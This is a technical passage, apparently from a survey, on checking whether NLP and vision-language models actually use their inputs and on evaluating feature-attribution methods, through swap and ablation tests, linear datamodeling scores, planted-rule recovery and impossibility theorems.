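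Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the models do use the premise, and that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore it, not proof. They add that the models overcame the shortcuts in many cases but not all. The exceptions were concentrated in edits that changed the correct label from neutral to entailment, where accuracy was only 42%.

Elazar and colleagues replaced the hand-written edits with automatic swaps, which let them test more models and tasks. One of the tasks was natural language inference.

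1. Run the trained model on the original pairs and keep those it does not label neutral.
2. Replace the premise with one from a randomly chosen example.
3. Run the model again and check whether its label changes. It should, because two unrelated sentences are normally neutral.
4. Repeat this with five random premises for each example and average the results.

For other tasks, the expected label after a swap is the equivalent of neutral, such as "no answer" for a question about an unrelated passage. Elazar and colleagues checked this assumption by hand on 50 swapped pairs per dataset and found that the original label was wrong for 92% to 100% of the new pairs. They dropped SNLI because neutral was the correct label for only 70% of its swapped pairs. SNLI's captions often describe similar people, so a random premise can still contradict the hypothesis.

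| Dataset and task | Predictions that changed after a swap |
|---|---|
| RTE, natural language inference | 97% to 100% |
| MNLI, natural language inference | 47% to 82% |
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about passages | 98% to 99.5% |
| VQA 2.0, image swapped | 64% to 65% |
| VQA 2.0, question swapped | 89% to 90% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on one input depends on the dataset and the model. When the premise was replaced with an unrelated one, models often kept their label on MNLI, where hypothesis-only models reached 61.7% accuracy, but almost never did on RTE.

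SQuAD 2.0 is their main example of a dataset that has strong clues but whose models still use both inputs. They consider the clues strong because a question-only model scored up to 98.5%. However, that model also received a random passage into which the researchers had inserted the answer, and the answer may have stood out from the text around it. The same type of model scored only 89.6% with the real passages, so the 98.5% probably doesn't measure clues in the questions.

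Swapping the image changed fewer answers than swapping the question, which suggests that the models were less attentive to images than to text, although Elazar and colleagues describe them as more attentive to images. Part of the difference between the two swaps comes from the test itself. For 4 of the 25 swapped images they checked, the original answer was still correct, usually because it was "no", so even a perfect model would have changed only about 84% of its answers when the image was swapped.

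Accuracy and sensitivity to the premise can move in opposite directions. With no worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 labelled 53.7% of MNLI pairs correctly and changed its label after 92.9% of the swaps. With nine, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its label after 62.0% of the swaps.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Srikanth and Rudinger's edits made the correct label neutral, RoBERTa-base was right 76% to 78% of the time. In the swap test on MNLI, which also makes neutral the expected label, the same kind of model changed its label 73% of the time. The datasets and replacement premises differ, so the match may be partly luck, but both figures fit a model that usually uses the premise and sometimes follows a clue in the hypothesis instead. Srikanth and Rudinger were disputing the claim that models ignore the premise, and a score of about three-quarters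 is good evidence that they don't. Elazar and colleagues compared MNLI with datasets where the score was near 100%, and three-quarters is low by that standard.

A high score in the swap test is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model could pass by checking whether the two texts share words, because random pairs rarely do. The keyword matches described in the previous section would be enough for this. Training on swapped pairs raised one model's swap-test score on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% but left its ordinary accuracy at 89.3%. The model may have learned to recognize mismatched pairs without getting better at using matching premises.

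Table questions need an adjustment when the system answers by picking a cell. If the new table lacks that cell, the answer has to change, even if the system barely used the original table. One could replace a medal table with another that includes the same country, or measure changes in the choice of operation rather than in the answer.

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) made more targeted changes to the infobox data. Suppose a table lists an album's release date as March 1979, and the statement is that the album came out at the end of that year. If the month in the table is changed to December, a model that uses the table should change its label from contradiction to entailment. If the row is deleted, it should choose neutral. The model they tested often failed such checks. It ignored relevant rows, depended too much on the statement's sentence structure,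 and relied on knowledge from its earlier training when that conflicted with the table. Yet the real tables had raised accuracy well above the level for statements alone, so a model can benefit from a table without using the right parts of it.

### Removing the image from recent models

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) blanked the image input in newer systems. They collected 540 images and told a language model to write four questions about each that could not be answered without the image. Eleven vision-language models answered the questions with the images. Six open models, with roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters, also answered them without the images. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four kinds of question.

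| Model | With the image | Without the image | Gain from the image, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.8% | 6.0% | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 26.9% | 3.7% | 23.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 24.4% | 5.0% | 19.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 23.4% | 4.1% | 19.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 25.4% | 6.9% | 18.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 20.2% | 4.1% | 16.1 |

Restoring the image therefore raised accuracy by 16 to 45 points. Singla and colleagues call this gap the image's contribution and take it as evidence that the questions require the image. That conclusion is well supported, at least for these models. But because the question stays in place throughout, the gap is a fixed-context effect measured in accuracy. It includes any effect that requires both the question and the image, so it isn't the image's share of the decision.

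Singla and colleagues don't report a run with the image but no question. Suppose that Qwen3.5-9B would answer 1% correctly in that case, because it would have no question to answer, and also 1% with neither input. Adding the question to the image would then raise accuracy by 49.8 points, compared with 44.8 for adding the image to the question. As in the running example, the two gains add up to more than the total rise from neither input to both, so neither gain is a share of that rise.

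The gap also depends on how good the model is. Phi-4's accuracy with the image was 20.2%, so the image could not have added more than 20.2 points. Removing the image cut Phi-4's accuracy by 80% and Qwen3.5-9B's by 88%, so the two models differ much less in relative terms than in points gained, which were 16 and 45.

Accuracy also leaves out any influence on wrong answers. If Phi-4 misreads a chart and gives the wrong number, the image determined its answer, but the gap is the same as if it had ignored the chart and guessed wrongly from the question. About 80% of its answers with the image were wrong, so the gap doesn't show how often it used the image rather than guessing. One could learn more by swapping in a similar chart with different numbers and checking whether the answer changes, including when the original answer was wrong.

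## How can one check the result, and does it hold for other tables?

The easiest way to check a set of word scores is to add them up. In the running example, the scores from integrated gradients should total 0.50, the question's fixed-context effect. If they total 0.43, the calculation probably used too few steps.

A correct total is hardly any evidence that the individual scores are right. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness pass this check trivially. Assigning the whole 0.50 to the word "the" would also pass. Accurate scores can also fail the check. Single-word deletion often fails when words interact, even though each score is exactly how much the output falls when that word is deleted.

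### Changing the words

Changing the question and running the model again is more informative. If the scores are right, changing high-scoring words should affect the answer more than changing low-scoring ones, as it did in the 2018 study. Researchers often automate this by deleting the few highest-scoring words and measuring how much the answer's probability falls, or by keeping only those words and measuring how much of the probability remains.

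Passing the test shows that the method found some influential words, but not that it ranked the rest correctly or that the sizes of its scores are right. The test also favours methods that remove words in the same way as the test does. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) note in *ContextCite* that no method can beat leave-one-out attribution on a test that removes the single highest-scoring segment. Leave-one-out has already measured the effect of removing each segment and ranked the most damaging removal first, so the test only repeats its calculation.

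The replacement used in the test can also affect which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by replacing the pixels that each method ranked highest. The order of the methods changed greatly with the type of replacement, such as a constant value or random noise.

This can happen even in a linear model. Suppose the output is x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores, so it does well on a test that replaces inputs with zeros. But if the test adds the same amount of noise to each input, the second input changes the output three times as much as the first, so ranking the inputs by their gradients, 1 and 3, does better. Picard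 and colleagues prove that, for linear models, integrated gradients is among the best methods when the test uses zeros, while methods based on the gradient alone are best when it adds random noise.

Someone who uses padding both as the baseline and in the deletion test learns mainly how the model responds to padding. Repeating the test with real words as replacements would show whether the ranking depends on using padding.

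Another option is to start with every input replaced and restore the highest-scoring ones first. Picard and colleagues found that this made the ranking of methods much more stable, but the stability came from a flaw in the test. About 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the model's training data, so methods scored well mostly by quickly making the image resemble that data again.

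None of these tests reveals the problem that Trinh and colleagues studied, where a supporting passage scores near zero because the model can already supply the facts without it. The tests miss this problem because removing the passage really does change little.

### Predicting the effect of unseen deletions

If the scores describe the model well, they should predict the effect of deleting a new combination of words. The linear datamodeling score measures how well they do. For a question with its table held fixed, it is calculated as follows.

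1. Draw m random subsets of the question's words, S₁ to Sₘ.
2. Run the model on each subset with the table intact, and record the probability of the original answer, v(Sⱼ).
3. Add up the attribution scores φᵢ of the words in each subset to get a predicted value.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation ρ between the predicted and actual values:

LDS = ρ( {v(Sⱼ)}, {Σ φᵢ over the words i in Sⱼ} ).

The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

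Park and colleagues introduced the measure in *TRAK* (2023) for attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted it to documents in a prompt and tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 random deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out attribution and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning.

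ContextCite has an advantage over leave-one-out here because it fits its scores to random deletions, and the test uses new random deletions of the same kind. The result shows that ContextCite can predict deletions it hasn't seen, but not that the scores predict what happens when someone rewrites a sentence instead of deleting it.

The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the scores. Suppose two words raise the answer's probability by 0.50, but only when both are present. Baseline Shapley gives each word 0.25, and single-word deletion gives each 0.50. Both methods get a linear datamodeling score of about 0.82 over the four possible subsets of the two words, so a user can't rely on this test to choose which numbers to report.

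A low correlation doesn't always mean the scores are wrong, either. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example with four groups of training data that also works with four words. Suppose a model answers correctly exactly when the question contains "most" or "highest" and also "gold" or "first-place". The output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each word has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the scores predict 1/2 for every pair of words, but only four of the six pairs produce a correct answer. If the test uses only pairs, the correlation is undefined because all the predictions are equal, even though the Shapley values are exact.

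Heidari and colleagues found the same loss in their experiments. A flexible statistical model predicted how well networks would perform after training on different subsets of eight data groups, with a correlation of 0.74. When they replaced its predictions with sums of its Shapley values, the correlation fell to 0.39. The model had captured interactions between the groups that a single score for each group couldn't express.

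### Recovering a planted rule

In the tests so far, nobody knows in advance which words the model uses. A researcher could solve this by planting a rule in a table system's training data, for example that every question containing the made-up word "zorp" has its answer in the first row. If the trained system follows this rule on new questions, "zorp" should have a high score for the operation "first".

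In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tests attribution methods on 86 cases with planted rules. The models read the input once and return a probability for each of several fixed options, without writing text. Some rules require two trigger words together, while others require only one of the two.

For the either-word rules, the methods had to find the pair of triggers from their interaction. The recovery rate was 57.1% to 82.1% when Delaunay calculated the scores from probabilities and 89.3% to 100% when he used log-odds. Once one trigger has brought the probability close to 1, the second can hardly raise it further but can still raise the log-odds. This choice mattered much less for rules that required both words, so a method that passes a test with one kind of rule may fail with the other.

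The direction of a change can also matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test of SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, on features inside a model. The test used 100 pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. SHAP distinguished the affected features from others fairly well when the edit inserted text, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.52 when the edit removed text.

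Recovering a planted rule is the strongest of these checks because researchers set the correct answer themselves instead of inferring it from another attribution or deletion test. But planted rules tend to be simpler than what a model learns from ordinary data, and a model trained on a planted rule isn't the model that people want to explain. Researchers also have to confirm that the model follows the rule, because if it doesn't, a low score for the rule's trigger may be correct.

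For fixed-context attribution, the rule should also depend on the table. Suppose "zorp" points to the first row only when the table has a date column. With the table held fixed, the word should then get a large score if the table has a date column and a score near zero if it doesn't. A method that identifies the word but gives it the same score for every table has failed to detect the date-column condition.

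### A sales forecast explained in a fixed order

Some methods avoid dividing credit among single inputs by restoring whole groups one after another. Kechyn's *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (September 2026) does this for a network that predicts grocery sales. The data contains 174,685 series, each recording the sales of one item in one store. For each series, the network receives 90 days of sales, with promotion days flagged, and forecasts the next 16 days.

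Kechyn replaces all inputs with reference values. He then restores them in a fixed order by named groups, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, and records how much each one changes the forecast. The starting forecast plus these changes equals the final forecast exactly.

The credit each group gets depends on the order in which the groups are restored. In the running example, the question would get 0.50 if restored after the table but 0.05 if restored before it. The last group always gets its fixed-context effect, because everything else is already in place, while the first gets the effect it has when the other inputs are blank. Kechyn acknowledges that another order or another set of reference values would change the credit. He uses one order throughout rather than averaging over several as the Shapley value does.

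He argues against the alternative of adding up SHAP scores within each group because positive and negative scores can cancel. For an item that is almost always on promotion, the promotion group could receive a share close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that promotions have no influence on the model. He does not compare the two methods numerically.

He tested the attributions on 30 series by replacing inputs in order of importance and checking whether the forecast changed faster than when he replaced them in random order. It did, by 0.22 on average, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard deviation across series was 0.24, so the ranking was much better for some series than for others. Beating a random order is also a low standard, and the importance ranking appears to come from SHAP scores for single inputs, in which case the test doesn't check the group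 contributions.

To study promotions, Kechyn took 40 series in which the item was on promotion on 15% to 85% of days. For each, he divided the average size of the SHAP scores on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02, but a few very high ratios raised the mean to 2.70. Neither average alone shows how much the series differed. About a fifth had ratios above 2, so the network seems to rely strongly on promotions for a minority of series and very little for most. This fits the small drop in forecast error, from 0.6137 to 0.6102, when the network was given promotion data.

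### From one table to many

Word scores can vary just as much between tables, and a result obtained with one table held fixed applies only to that table. A word might even have opposite effects on different tables. Suppose that half of the tables have a rank column, and that adding "top" to a question changes the probability that a system chooses the operation "first" as follows.

| | Without "top" | With "top" | Effect |
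|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with a rank column | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Tables without one | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average effect is zero, as for a word that the system ignores, even though "top" changes the probability by 0.4 on every table. This example uses the choice of an operation because the same operations are available for every table, whereas the answers usually differ from one table to another.

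The remedy is to plot the effect for each table before averaging, as individual conditional expectation curves do. Each curve shows how the output for one example changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. A word is either present or absent, so each curve here is a line between two points. Half of the lines would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and half would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, so their average would be flat.

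Colouring the lines by a property of the table, such as whether it has a rank column, can suggest why the lines differ. One could test that explanation by adding a rank column to the tables that lack one and checking whether the effect of "top" reverses.

The plot shows only the tables that someone has tried. If a word has the opposite effect on a tenth of tables, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 30 has a 4% chance. The question should also make sense for every table in the sample, or the lines may differ only because the question doesn't fit some of the tables.

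### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Even for a single table, a correct score may not tell people what they want to know. For example, a positive score for an applicant's income in a loan decision may not mean that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for complete and linear methods, using an input's score to infer the effect of changing that input can be no better than guessing. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

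The main theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one input moves within some distance of its actual value and the others stay fixed. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline, which may be a single input or a whole distribution, lies at least partly outside that range.
- The model could be any of a large set, which includes models that combine the behaviour in question inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

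Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls. Take the rule's lowest chance of being right among all rising models, and its lowest chance among all falling models. By the theorem, these two chances add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the actual input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A computes 0.5x, and model B computes x up to 0.75 and 1.5 − x above that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 0.5 in both. But raising the input to 1.2 raises A's output to 0.6 and lowers B's to 0.3. The score depends on how the output changed between the baseline and the actual input, but the user wants to know how it would change if the input moved from its actual value. For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't mean that the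 output is insensitive to the input.

The theorem covers the worst case, and the scores might do better on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the score disagreed with the actual direction of change for between a quarter and half of the models. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing, both at telling whether raising an input would raise the output and at telling whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The tests changed inputs by up to 10% of their range, so it isn't surprising that scores based on a distant baseline predicted the effects poorly.

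The theorems limit what a user can learn from the scores, but not what a user can learn by running the model. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output reacts to an input anywhere within a distance δ of its actual value. They can try n random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the output reacts by at least ε somewhere, and never changes by more than L per unit of input, the chance of detecting this is at least

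1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

and an input without any effect never causes a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost rises quickly when inputs can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs would take about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

Their proof covers inputs that vary continuously, but they expect it to extend to inputs with more than a few possible values, such as a word position in a question. We therefore can't rely on the score for "gold" to predict what would happen if the question said "silver" instead. Finding out takes one more run of the model with the same table. The fixed-context effect of the whole question, 0.50, also comes from a direct test, running the model with and without the question, so the theorems don't cast doubt on it.
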